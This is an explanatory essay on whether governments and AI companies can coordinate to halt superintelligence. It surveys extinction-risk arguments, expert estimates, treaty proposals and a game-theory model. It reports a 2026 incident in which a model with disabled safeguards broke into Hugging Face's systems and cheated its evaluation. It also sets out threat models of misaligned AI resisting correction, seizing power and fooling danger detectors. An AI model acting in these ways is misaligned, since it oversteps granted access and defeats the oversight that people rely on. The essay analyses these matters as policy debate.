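# Can humanity coordinate to avoid extinction from superintelligence? The argument that it cannot, and what people mean by it

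## Superintelligence, extinction and the argument that nobody can stop the race

Superintelligence is AI that substantially surpasses humans at all or nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it yet, but several leading AI companies openly aim to. Many AI researchers, including some at those companies, warn that it could cause human extinction. If they are right, the obvious remedy is for companies and governments to agree to slow or stop the work. A common reply is that they cannot, because there are too many rivals, none of them trusts the rest, and anyone who holds back only lets someone else build it first.

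### Why superintelligence might be lethal

Superintelligence differs from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which performs at roughly human level across all cognitive domains. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) expect AGI to come first and to speed up the development of superintelligence, because AI that can do AI research could help design its successors. They think this process might produce substantially superhuman systems within months or a few years.

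Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has studied the risk from superintelligence for two decades and holds one of the most pessimistic views of it. *The Problem*, MIRI's 2025 introduction to the risk, explains why AI progress would be unlikely to pause at the human level. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, started with no knowledge of the game and outclassed every human player in three days, without training on any human games. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and connecting ten times as many chips can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power.

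Superior ability alone does not make an AI dangerous. The worry is misalignment, meaning that the AI's behaviour serves goals other than those its developers intended. Alignment is the technical work of preventing this. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, sets out the usual argument in three steps before criticising it.

The first is that superhuman AI will probably be goal-directed. Companies want AI that can finish long projects, which means steering towards an outcome despite obstacles. An AI can do this without human-like desires. MIRI gives the example of Stockfish, a chess program that finds another route to a win whatever the opponent does.

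The next claim is that the AI's goals will probably be wrong. Developers train an AI by adjusting billions or trillions of numerical weights until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing its goals in code. Many different underlying goals could produce the same good behaviour in training. MIRI compares this with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but gave them a taste for sweet and fatty food. That taste once led humans to nutritious food, but now it also leads them to junk food.

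The last step is that superhuman systems with bad goals would end up in control. Gaining resources and staying switched on help with almost any goal, so a capable system with the wrong goal would tend to resist correction and acquire power. Humans could then die because the system treats them as an obstacle, or because what it does with the planet kills them as a side effect. In Grace's outline, this could happen fast or through a gradual loss of wealth and influence to machines.

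Each step has critics. Grace doubts that economic demand favours relentless optimisers, since most customers would prefer a system that does its job predictably. She also asks how close an AI's values must come to human ones. Image generators learn human faces well enough that they almost never leave out the nose, and values learned equally well might be good enough.

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely because AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs. They argue that it could do without people only after somebody had automated everything from mining to chip-making, which would take a long time, and that humans could step in at each stage. Their point about speed is fair, but they assume that humans could agree to step in, which people who call coordination impossible deny.

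Others reject the premise that superintelligence is coming, at least from today's companies. In September 2026, the computer scientist Cal Newport wrote in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create it.

### What experts estimate

The most cited figures come from an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues, reported by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 of them answered a question about the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high answers.

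Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raised the possibility that the survey leaned towards alarm. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the survey by pointing out that four different wordings drew similar answers, with a median of 5% on three and 10% on the other. This addresses the wording but not who chose to reply, although Grace and colleagues did check for participation bias. Answers can differ greatly depending on who responds. Before a public event on the subject at Harvard, the organisers asked their audience a slightly altered version of the question, and the median answer was between 40% and 60%.

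The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports newer forecasts, from May and June 2026. Its panel of experts estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI will directly cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert puts this at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and at 10% if progress is rapid enough for AI to match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work. These numbers are not directly comparable with the 2023 ones, because such a catastrophe could fall far short of extinction.

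Individual researchers differ far more. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post that accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives" and drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, the company's head of alignment science, publicly agreed that the danger was real. Writers including Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, and the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, then collected other people's estimates. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* added one from Google DeepMind.

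| Who | Event | Estimate | Reported | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | Existential catastrophe | 99.99% | Sept 2026 | Scribner |
| MIRI's research leadership | Extinction, without an aggressive policy response soon | Over 90% | 2025 | MIRI |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% | Sept 2026 | Klainerman |
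| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Extinction | About 50% | Oct 2026 | Klainerman |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Catastrophe on the scale of civilisation | 10–25% | Nov 2025 | Scher and colleagues |
| Geoffrey Hinton, deep learning pioneer | Existential catastrophe | 10–20% | Aug 2026 | Scribner |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Extinction within ten years | Over 10% | Sept 2026 | Klainerman |
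| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | Extinction | At least 10% | Sept 2026 | The Jerusalem Post |

Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, gives no number and considers such a catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Nor is extinction what most researchers mention first. A team at University College London asked over 4,000 of them what worried them most about AI, and the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that the existential threat was not the main answer. (A researcher could give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about disinformation, so the two surveys do not contradict each other.)

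In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, the journalist Amanda Shendruk (2026) objects that no data support any of these probabilities. Hinton largely agrees, and told CNN that anyone who offers such a figure is "really just making a wild guess". The numbers are therefore weak evidence about the size of the risk, but better evidence that many well-informed people, including some who build the systems, sincerely believe it is serious.

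### Who would have to agree, and to what

Coordination means that several actors limit what they do because the others limit it too. The actors closest to superintelligence are a few American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek are behind them. The American and Chinese governments can regulate their own companies and bargain with each other. The companies that design and make advanced AI chips also matter, because the largest training runs need thousands of those chips and few firms can make them.

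Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. Both figures are rough, and they measure the time to reach the frontier of 2025, not superintelligence.

These actors could agree to pace AI development or to halt it. Pacing is deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. A halt is an agreed stop to AI development beyond a set level until stated conditions are met. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies ask only that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would need.

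Either aim could take several legal forms. In an industry pact, companies promise one another to respect some limit, which binds only the companies that sign. A domestic law binds every company in a country, but not companies abroad. In a treaty, states agree on rules that each then imposes at home. Researchers at MIRI have drafted one. The forms can also build on each other. Heads of AI companies who called for a slowdown in 2026 wanted to give government regulation time to catch up.

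The best-known public demand is for a halt. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to last until two conditions hold:

1. there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably"; and
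2. there is "strong public buy-in".

A later count put the number of signatures at 71,390. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, the signatories include five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and political figures from both left and right. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The October statement contains no plan for who would impose the prohibition or how, and people who call coordination impossible criticise that omission.

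### The argument in six steps

Grace, who doubts the argument, calls it "common wisdom" in *An easy coordination problem?* (2026). It usually comes in a sentence or two. Written out in full, it has four premises and two conclusions:

1. Building superintelligence offers a large advantage to whoever does it.
2. Many actors can build it, or soon will be able to.
3. None of them can trust the others to refrain.
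4. No authority can compel them all to refrain.
5. So someone will build it.
6. So efforts to stop it are wasted, and one should race, or work only on making it safe.

Each premise is at least plausible. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo hopes for international coordination but accepts something close to (1). In Rodriguez's summary of their interview, whoever first builds a robot economy run by superintelligence gains unheard-of economic and military advantages. Scher and colleagues' estimates of catch-up times lend some support to (2). *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an example of (3): in 2026, President Trump resisted calls to slow AI development out of concern that China would gain an advantage. The absence of a world government supports (4).

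The advice in (6) does not follow from the forecast in (5) without further assumptions. Suppose governments agree on a halt, but it collapses after ten years and someone builds superintelligence. The forecast would have come true, but the effort would not have been wasted if researchers had used the ten years to make progress on alignment. To reach (6), one must also assume that trying to stop superintelligence would change nothing important about when it arrives, who builds it or how safe it is.

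The advice to race also assumes that the world is better off if one's own side wins. If MIRI is right that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would probably kill everyone, it hardly matters who builds it first, and racing only means it gets built sooner. Working on safety is a separate recommendation, since a person can do it without helping anyone build superintelligence faster.

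Someone can also recommend racing while rejecting (5). They may believe that a halt is feasible but not want one, because they think the danger is small and the benefits are large. Elon Musk's stated position is closer to the full argument. He has called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation, and has indicated that he takes part in the race because he believes it would happen without him.

The steps need different kinds of evidence. The meaning of (5) depends on what "cannot coordinate" means, so the next section separates the senses. Premise (1) depends on what the actors believe they would win, and the section after that uses game theory to examine whether they would hold back if they all expected catastrophe. The history of other dangerous technologies comes next. It bears on the inference from (1)–(4) to (5) because earlier rivals also had something to gain and little reason to trust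 one another. The section on verification and enforcement tests (2), (3) and (4) together by examining how many actors could build superintelligence in secret, whether verification can replace trust, and what states could do to a violator. Two sections then apply (3) and (4), first to the AI companies and then to the United States and China. The last section covers conclusion (6) and whether poor odds are a reason not to try.

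## What people mean when they say coordination is impossible

The forecast that someone will build superintelligence whatever the danger rests on the statement that humanity cannot coordinate to prevent it. People who make this statement, the impossibility claim, mean at least six different things:

- No agreement could be verified.
- No agreement would be stable.
- Leaders will not want an agreement in time.
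- An agreement is possible but unlikely.
- An agreement is possible but would cost too much.
- The danger is not real, so nobody will or should pay to avoid it.

Of the six claims, only those about verification and stability describe an obstacle that would remain if everyone wanted an agreement. Many people hold more than one of the six, but separating them is still useful because evidence that refutes one may not affect the others.

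### Six claims in the same words

Verification is how each party to an agreement checks that the others are keeping it. Someone who calls an agreement unverifiable means that a state or company could build superintelligence before the others found out. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor come close to this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, when they write that watching the data centres where developers train AI will become "increasingly impractical as training costs decrease". Kaplan (2026), in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, adds that a large data centre seen from a satellite might be mining bitcoin or processing Amazon orders.

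A realistic trial could refute the claim. One team would try to hide a large training run, and another would look for it using only the inspections and intelligence that a treaty would allow. If the searchers nearly always found the run, the claim would be hard to defend. The claim may also be false now and become true later. Scher and colleagues believe their draft treaty would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today, but warn that advances in AI could weaken it.

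Even a verifiable agreement is unstable if a party would gain enough from breaking it to do so openly, or if each party expects another to break it first. In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part of his essay series Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner says that if the race is tight, any arms control around superintelligence looks "extremely unstable".

Aschenbrenner compares partial and total nuclear disarmament. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union made deep cuts but kept thousands of warheads each, so neither could have overpowered the other by secretly building more. If nobody had any warheads, the first country to build a few would dominate the rest. He thinks a halt to AI would resemble the world without warheads, because a lead of a few months in superintelligence could be decisive.

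Refuting him would take evidence that the other parties could discover and stop a cheat's project well before it produced a decisive advantage. If the cheat needed three years to gain that advantage, and the others could find and stop the project within one, cheating would gain little.

Sometimes the claim that an agreement would be unstable is a judgement of the other side's character. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence policy institute, explains China's interest in AI arms control partly by saying that Beijing "intends to cheat". A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten told another sceptic, "You've just ruled out all arms control treaties", and pointed out that many such treaties exist. This is a good objection to general distrust, but not to a specific reason for expecting the other side to cheat on this agreement.

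Other people think that an agreement could work but that leaders will not want one until it is too late. *People will try to make ASI* (artificial superintelligence) is an online dialogue between Alice, who fears superintelligence, and Bob, who trusts people not to build something that would kill them. Alice replies that it is "nearly impossible to build consensus around a theoretical idea", because AI companies have a business interest in believing their products are safe, people soon treat each new ability as normal, and those who have called the worriers idiots would have to swallow their pride.

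Whether this claim is true depends on how soon superintelligence arrives and how fast opinion changes. Leaders would refute it by opening serious negotiations, or by accepting a real economic cost to slow AI, while there was still time for an agreement to matter. Scher and colleagues agree with Alice about the present, writing that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist.

People who call coordination "impossible" often mean that it is improbable. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI wrote that policy efforts towards a global moratorium seemed "very unlikely to save us". It still made policy and communications its top priorities, because every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to succeed. A single event can't refute a low probability estimate, but a series of surprising events can cast doubt on it. Someone who gives a moratorium a 2% chance presumably also thinks the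 steps towards it are unlikely, such as formal talks between the United States and China. If those steps keep happening, 2% was probably too low.

Some people accept that governments could act but object to the harm this would do. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan warn that trying to keep powerful AI out of the wrong hands could lead to a "permanent expansion of government powers". They object most to measures that target harms nobody has yet seen, restrict companies instead of the people who misuse their products, and bypass normal lawmaking. They recall that the American government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It later dropped the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

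They would rather spend the effort on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, through measures such as better screening of synthetic biology orders and help for hospitals and power grids in defending their computers. This makes sense for the risks they mainly discuss, cyberattacks and bioweapons, but it is less clear what resilience would mean if nobody were left to recover. A cheaper agreement that still worked would count against the cost objection, as would signs that the danger is greater than the objector assumed.

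Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, is the clearest example of someone who thinks the danger is not real. His essay is subtitled "You can't ban something that doesn't exist." He argues that intelligence is a subjective judgement, more like beauty than a measurable quantity, that all self-improvement reaches a limit, and that computers have only the goals people give them. His claim about goals is the easiest to test. An AI that persistently pursued an aim nobody had given it, and resisted its operators' attempts to correct it, would be evidence against that claim.

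Kaplan cites an incident from July 2026 as evidence for his side. OpenAI had disabled a model's safeguards for a cybersecurity test, and the model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Kaplan says it then finished its assigned task and reported the results. Yet he also says it used flaws in both companies' systems to "cheat the evaluation", which testers don't normally ask a model to do. Cheating on a test is far from wanting to exterminate anyone, but it is hard to describe a model that does so as a computer waiting for instructions.

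### The disbelief explanation

Some advocates of a halt suspect that the other five claims often come down to the last one. On this view, people usually call coordination impossible because they do not believe that superintelligence is near or dangerous. This is the disbelief explanation. As an argument, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Whether states can agree on a halt depends mostly on how badly their leaders want one.
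2. How badly leaders want one depends on how dangerous they believe superintelligence to be.
3. People who call a halt infeasible are picturing leaders who see little danger.
4. They picture such leaders because they see little danger themselves, or because they reason as if there were little.
5. So the impossibility claim usually reflects the speaker's attitude to the danger. It is weak evidence about what leaders would do if they were convinced.

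The second half of step 4 comes from David Krueger, a computer scientist who helped set up the British government's AI Safety Institute. According to Mattila's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, Krueger thinks human extinction is "more likely than not" unless governments change course. In 2026 he argued that even people who believe the risk is real, substantial and imminent tend to think about policy as though it were not, and then cannot imagine how others would naturally react to the horror of the situation.

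Krueger's example is a proposal to get rid of advanced AI chips, which many people dismiss as too extreme. He thinks it would clearly be worth doing to avoid, say, a 10% chance of extinction within ten years. He expects public concern to grow quickly, from too little to support any serious regulation to so much that abolishing the chips looks moderate. He also thinks a ban has advantages that experts overlook. It is simple enough for people to understand and trust, and it appeals to those who worry less about extinction than about their jobs or about governments and companies gaining too much power.

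Krueger called the obstacles political rather than technical in another essay that year, which announced Evitable, an organisation he founded to campaign against the race to superintelligence. He asked readers to imagine North Korea trying to build the world's first nuclear weapon, rather than just its own first. He doubts that the United States would have allowed it. Since nobody has superintelligence yet, he thinks governments could find more will to prevent it than they ever found to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

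Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and his colleague Nate Soares apply similar reasoning to states in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that no nation would reject a ban if it understood the threat. Their example is North Korea, which broke international law to get nuclear weapons but has not fired them at its enemies, because its leaders do not want to die. If the leaders of several major powers believed that their own survival depended on nobody building superintelligence, they could threaten any country that tried, and even a leader who disagreed would probably not test them. For Yudkowsky and Soares, the open question is whether world leaders will come to hold that belief.

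Miotti (2026) writes in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. That is probably true, but leaders can misjudge their country's interests and act against them.

Step 3 does not accuse anyone of a mistake. Most leaders today do not behave as if they expected to die from superintelligence, so a forecaster should picture them that way. The mistake comes when someone treats a forecast about unconvinced leaders as a forecast about convinced ones. Two conditional probabilities are involved: the chance of a halt if leaders are not convinced of the danger, and the chance of a halt if they are. The overall chance is an average of the two, weighted by how likely leaders are to be convinced in time:

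P(halt) = P(convinced) × P(halt | convinced) + P(not convinced) × P(halt | not convinced)

Suppose two people, Ana and Ben, both say that there is about a 7% chance of a halt. The numbers are invented.

| | Leaders convinced in time | Halt if convinced | Halt if not convinced | Halt overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10% | 60% | 1% | 6.9% |
| Ben | 80% | 8% | 1% | 6.6% |

Both might call coordination practically impossible, but for different reasons. Ana doubts that leaders will be convinced, but thinks they would probably coordinate if they were. Ben expects leaders to be convinced but thinks they will fail anyway, perhaps because he believes cheating would be too easy. If a campaign raised the chance of convincing leaders by ten percentage points, Ana's estimate of the chance of coordination would rise to about 13%, while Ben's would barely change. Ben's estimate would double if better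 inspections doubled the chance that convinced leaders succeed.

The disbelief explanation fits Ana's forecast, at least as an account of why leaders fail to act, but not Ben's. According to this explanation, many sceptics look at the 1% in Ana's row, where leaders are unconvinced, and wrongly assume that the 60% must be about as low.

"Convinced" can mean very different things. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that their critics have in mind a 95% chance that AI brings its creator great wealth and power and a 5% chance that it kills everyone. They accept that some state might be reckless enough to take that bet, but they think building superintelligence with anything like present knowledge would be suicide. But 5% was also the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. A president who adopted the typical researcher's opinion would be close to the odds at which Yudkowsky and Soares accept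 that some state might gamble.

So their argument works only if leaders accept something like MIRI's view of the danger. Krueger thinks even a 10% risk justifies drastic action. That may be right for humanity as a whole, but a government might still be tempted to gamble if it thinks it would win the other 90% of the time.

### People who fear superintelligence and still despair

The disbelief explanation does not fit everyone, because several people who fear superintelligence also call a halt hopeless, as Yudkowsky once did.

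On April Fools' Day 2022, he wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, or even try very hard, and that people like him should help it to die with "slightly more dignity". His pessimism was serious. MIRI later explained that it had, until recently, placed much more hope in a technical solution because the difficulties of a worldwide moratorium had seemed so obvious, although it had seen little technical progress either.

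Sceptics in the online debates of that period proposed a test for anyone who hoped to ban dangerous AI. They should first get a ban on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, because that should be easier. One participant pointed out that the United States had only ever suspended federal funding for such work, and had lifted the suspension after three years. The same person suspected a general problem in which a few specialists care intensely about keeping their field open while the public cares only a little about closing it. Someone can be pessimistic about bans for these reasons and still believe that viruses and AI are dangerous.

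MIRI says it then redirected its effort because its hope for a technical solution in time had fallen further and the public had taken its warnings better than it expected. In March 2023, Yudkowsky published an article in TIME calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, and it was the most visited page on TIME's website for a week. He and his colleagues were surprised by how sensibly many non-specialists reacted when they first heard about the risk. Later that year, MIRI's chief executive attended a Senate forum on AI, which the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking everyone for their probability of doom. By 2024, MIRI described its objective as convincing the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and called this "the most viable path".

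Yudkowsky despaired of a treaty even though he believed in the danger, so he is a counterexample to the simple form of the disbelief explanation. Krueger's form fits better, because MIRI had underestimated how well ordinary people and politicians would react once told about the risk, which is the error Krueger describes. But the better reactions made MIRI's estimate only slightly less bleak.

Some critics think the treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares now propose is much too weak for the danger they describe. One compared their book to a warning that drug cartels are about to start a war on your street, followed by a plea for the homeowners' association to condemn violence. The critic argued that if the threat were real, a proportionate response might be a world government or a worldwide hunt for everyone who knows how to build advanced AI, and that even those would probably fail. Defenders of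 the book replied that its plan doesn't require a world government, only an agreement among a few large powers to bomb any data centre they could not monitor.

The critic seems to grant the danger only for the sake of argument. So does an essayist in Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, who considers some of the premises "pretty likely but not proven" and others "very unlikely but not disproven". Even assuming them all, the essayist calls the campaigners' political strategy "hopelessly confused", though that criticism applies to one strategy and another might do better. Both writers ask what would follow if the danger were real, which sceptics supposedly fail to do, and both still expect failure.

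Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence soon, warns of "extreme safety risks" during the period when AI systems are rapidly improving themselves, and says that humanity may need to slow down for six months at the critical moment. Yet he calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". If the American and Chinese governments ever understood AI well enough to take the risk seriously, he argues, they would also understand that falling a few months behind could leave them behind for good.

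This challenges the idea of imagining convinced leaders while holding everything else fixed, because whatever convinces them of the danger will probably also convince them of the power superintelligence offers. The 60% in Ana's row would then be far too high, since the leaders she imagines see only the danger.

Disbelief still partly explains Aschenbrenner's position. He takes the risk of losing control seriously, but he treats it as a technical problem that a country with a comfortable lead could manage. The existential risk he ranks highest is that people will use AI to invent new means of mass killing. He does not share Yudkowsky and Soares's belief that superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who built it. If he did, his advice to win the race would make no sense.

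He does want an agreement with China, but only once it is clear that the United States will win the race. An alliance of democracies would first build a lead of perhaps two years, then offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference in return for accepting safety rules and limits on who can have the technology. So by "fanciful" he means that rivals will not agree while the race is still close. Critics object that his plan also needs a government that fully grasps the danger, and that this government would then have to solve a series of open scientific problems within months. They think such a government could organise a ban more easily.

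Alice, in *People will try to make ASI*, argues that even widespread agreement about the danger would probably not lead to regulation that saves us. People would treat each sign of danger as proof that their own side must build ASI first. The rules would have to cover hardware improvements as well as the size of training runs, and governments have a poor record even with modest AI laws. Companies that had spent a fortune on a model would also not want to throw it away. If a "danger detector light" came on, they would keep training until it turned off, perhaps by teaching the model to fool the detector.

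Her first reason assumes that people still expect the winner to survive, so it describes leaders who are only partly convinced of the danger. The other two do not depend on that doubt, because a government could sincerely fear superintelligence and still write bad rules, or let companies persuade it that they had fixed the problem.

One writer who argues that advanced AI may be impossible to make safe says people have repeatedly told him and another researcher that nobody can overcome the capitalist forces behind AI research. These people conclude that the only thing left is to work tirelessly for a small chance of alignment, and they take the danger seriously enough to devote their working lives to it.

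### Doubters with separate reasons

Narayanan and Kapoor seem at first to fit the disbelief explanation well. They consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss, and they call non-proliferation "infeasible to enforce". They use "non-proliferation" to mean policies that limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI, such as licences, export controls and bans on releasing models for anyone to download.

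But their reasons for calling it infeasible could all be true even if superintelligence were certain to kill everyone. They say that many organisations already know how to build capable models and share their code, data and methods. They also say that a wealthy state can easily afford the training, and that better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the cost. In their 2026 essay, they add that AI has no physical bottleneck like the enriched uranium in nuclear controls, and that rival states can match the best models within months.

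They also accept that beliefs about the danger matter. If future AI were a superintelligence, they write, non-proliferation would be appealing and "possibly even a necessary" policy. They expect that defending against superintelligence would require humanity to unite as if against a common enemy. They object that this would concentrate power and worsen the risks they take more seriously. They think control would be hard in any case, and that the extreme measures that might make it work are unjustified because the case for extreme danger is weak.

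Their argument also only partly applies to a halt. Non-proliferation lets a few actors go ahead while keeping others out, so those kept out always have something to steal or copy. Under a halt, nobody would be building the next model for them to imitate. A rival who can catch up within months of seeing OpenAI's latest system might need much longer to go beyond it alone. The spread of knowledge and the falling cost of training would still be problems, and they might get worse the longer a halt lasted.

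Kaplan also combines disbelief with a practical objection, and the objection doesn't depend on the disbelief. If he became convinced that superintelligence was real and lethal, he would lose his main reason for opposing a ban, but he could still ask how an inspector would tell a dangerous data centre from one that streams films.

### How often is disbelief the reason?

These cases show that the disbelief explanation is true of some people and false of others, but not that it is *usually* true. To show that, someone would need to survey the same people on how dangerous they think superintelligence is and whether they think states could agree to stop it. No such survey seems to exist. Existing surveys cover researchers' probabilities of extinction and how many people want AI development to slow down, but people can want a slowdown without thinking it feasible. For now, the evidence for "usually"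 is anecdotal and comes mostly from people who write essays about AI, who are unlikely to be typical.

Researchers could test this explanation by asking people for three probabilities: that superintelligence causes extinction, that an effective halt happens, and that an effective halt would happen if the American and Chinese leaders were convinced that superintelligence would kill everyone. If the explanation is right, people who see less danger should give lower answers to the second question, and many of them should give a much higher answer to the third than to the second.

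Even a strong correlation would not show which one causes the other. Disbelief might make people pessimistic about a treaty, because they cannot imagine anyone wanting one. Pessimism might also lead to disbelief, because a person who thinks nothing can stop superintelligence has a motive to decide that it will be harmless rather than live with a terrible prospect they can do nothing about.

One reply to the disbelief explanation is that a person's motive for making an argument doesn't show that the argument is wrong. If Kapoor and Narayanan say that rivals can copy the best models within months, the way to answer them is to find out how long copying takes, whatever they think about misalignment. The explanation is more useful when a speaker simply says that a treaty will never happen and offers no argument. The listener then has only the speaker's judgement to go on, and can reasonably ask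 what the speaker assumed in making it.

The other reply is that treaty advocates may have motives of their own. Someone who believes that everyone will die without a treaty has a strong reason to want to believe one is achievable. Krueger wrote in his essay for Evitable that his cause was just and the truth was on his side, and that this meant his side could win. A reader replied that it doesn't mean that. Sceptics can fairly suspect that some advocates think a treaty is feasible because they think it is necessary, just as advocates suspect sceptics of calling a treaty infeasible because they don't believe in the danger. This suspicion applies less to MIRI, which says openly that its preferred plan will probably fail.

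The argument that leaders who understand the threat will stop racing also becomes impossible to test if its advocates assume that any leader who keeps racing has not understood. To avoid this, advocates need a sign of belief that is separate from the decision to stop. They might look at what leaders say in private, or at whether leaders fund precautions that bring no advantage over rivals. If leaders who showed such signs of belief still refused a workable agreement, Yudkowsky and Soares would be wrong about them.

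### Questions that separate the claims

In conversation, a few questions usually reveal which claim a person holds.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| If every leader were convinced that superintelligence would kill everyone, would an agreement still fail? | The problem is verification, stability or plain incompetence | The problem is what leaders believe |
| If inspectors could find every secret project, would it still fail? | Stability | Verification |
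| Could anything make leaders want an agreement before it is too late? | "Impossible" probably means "unlikely" | Leaders will not want one in time |
| If an agreement were certain to work, would you still oppose it? | The objection is to its cost, or to the idea that there is a danger | The objection is to its feasibility |
| Would you still oppose it if you thought the risk of extinction was 50%? | The cost is too high | The speaker thinks the danger is small or unreal |

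Whether convinced leaders would keep an agreement may depend on how high they think the risk is. Someone could reasonably expect an agreement to hold among leaders who put the risk at 95% and collapse among leaders who put it at 10%. That person would agree with Yudkowsky and Soares about leaders who expect to die, and with Aschenbrenner about leaders who think they will probably win.

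## Would restraint hold if everyone believed in the danger?

Yudkowsky and Soares expect leaders who understand superintelligence to stop building it, while Aschenbrenner expects them to race harder. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show which assumptions lead to each forecast, but it can't predict what real leaders will do. Even so, people who claim coordination is impossible often rely on game theory when they call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma.

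### Prisoner's dilemmas and assurance games

In the prisoner's dilemma, police question two suspects separately. Each gets a shorter sentence by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both would do better if both stayed silent than if both betrayed each other. If an AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing towards superintelligence whether or not its rival holds back, although both would prefer that neither raced. A promise to hold back is then worth little, because each side would gain by breaking it even if it were sure the other side would keep its word.

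In an assurance game, each side prefers to hold if the other holds, but to race if the other races. Game theorists also call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together. A hunter who expects his partner to wander off should hunt a hare instead. It is a Nash equilibrium for both sides to hold, and also for both to race, meaning that in either case neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. An agreement to hold can therefore last without penalties if each side is confident that the other will keep it.

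### A worked example

Suppose two equally matched countries each decide whether to race. The values below are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

- The sole winner of the race gets W = 100.
- If both sides hold, each gets S = 60.
- The loser gets L = 20.
- If humanity goes extinct, each gets E = −900.

Let q be the risk of extinction if one side races, and p the risk if both do. If both race and humanity survives, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 60 on average. One side's expected payoffs are then:

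| | If the other side holds | If the other side races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | 60 | 20(1 − q) − 900q |
| Race | 100(1 − q) − 900q | 60(1 − p) − 900p |

When both risks are 1%, a side does better by racing whatever the other side does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. If the other side holds, racing brings 90 and holding brings 60. If the other side races, racing brings about 50 and holding brings 11.

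When both risks are 10%, racing against a side that holds brings 0 and holding still brings 60. Neither side would now break an agreement that it expected the other to keep. Holding is the best reply to holding when

S ≥ (1 − q)W + qE, which means q ≥ (W − S)/(W − E) = 40/1,000 = 4%.

With these payoffs, the game the two sides are playing depends on how likely they think disaster is. The game changes at a probability just below 5%, which was the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, but different payoffs would change that threshold.

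Believing in the danger does not guarantee restraint. At a 10% risk, a side that expects its rival to race has a payoff of −36 if it races and −72 if it holds back. Both countries could fear extinction and prefer a halt, yet still race because neither trusts the other to stop.

How much trust they need depends on the risk. At 10%, holding is the better choice for a side that sees at least a 37.5% chance that its rival will hold. The same calculation for other risks, with p equal to q, gives:

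| Risk of extinction | Confidence needed that the other side will hold |
|---|---|
| 1% | No level is enough |
| 5% | 79% |
| 10% | 37.5% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 50% | 4% |

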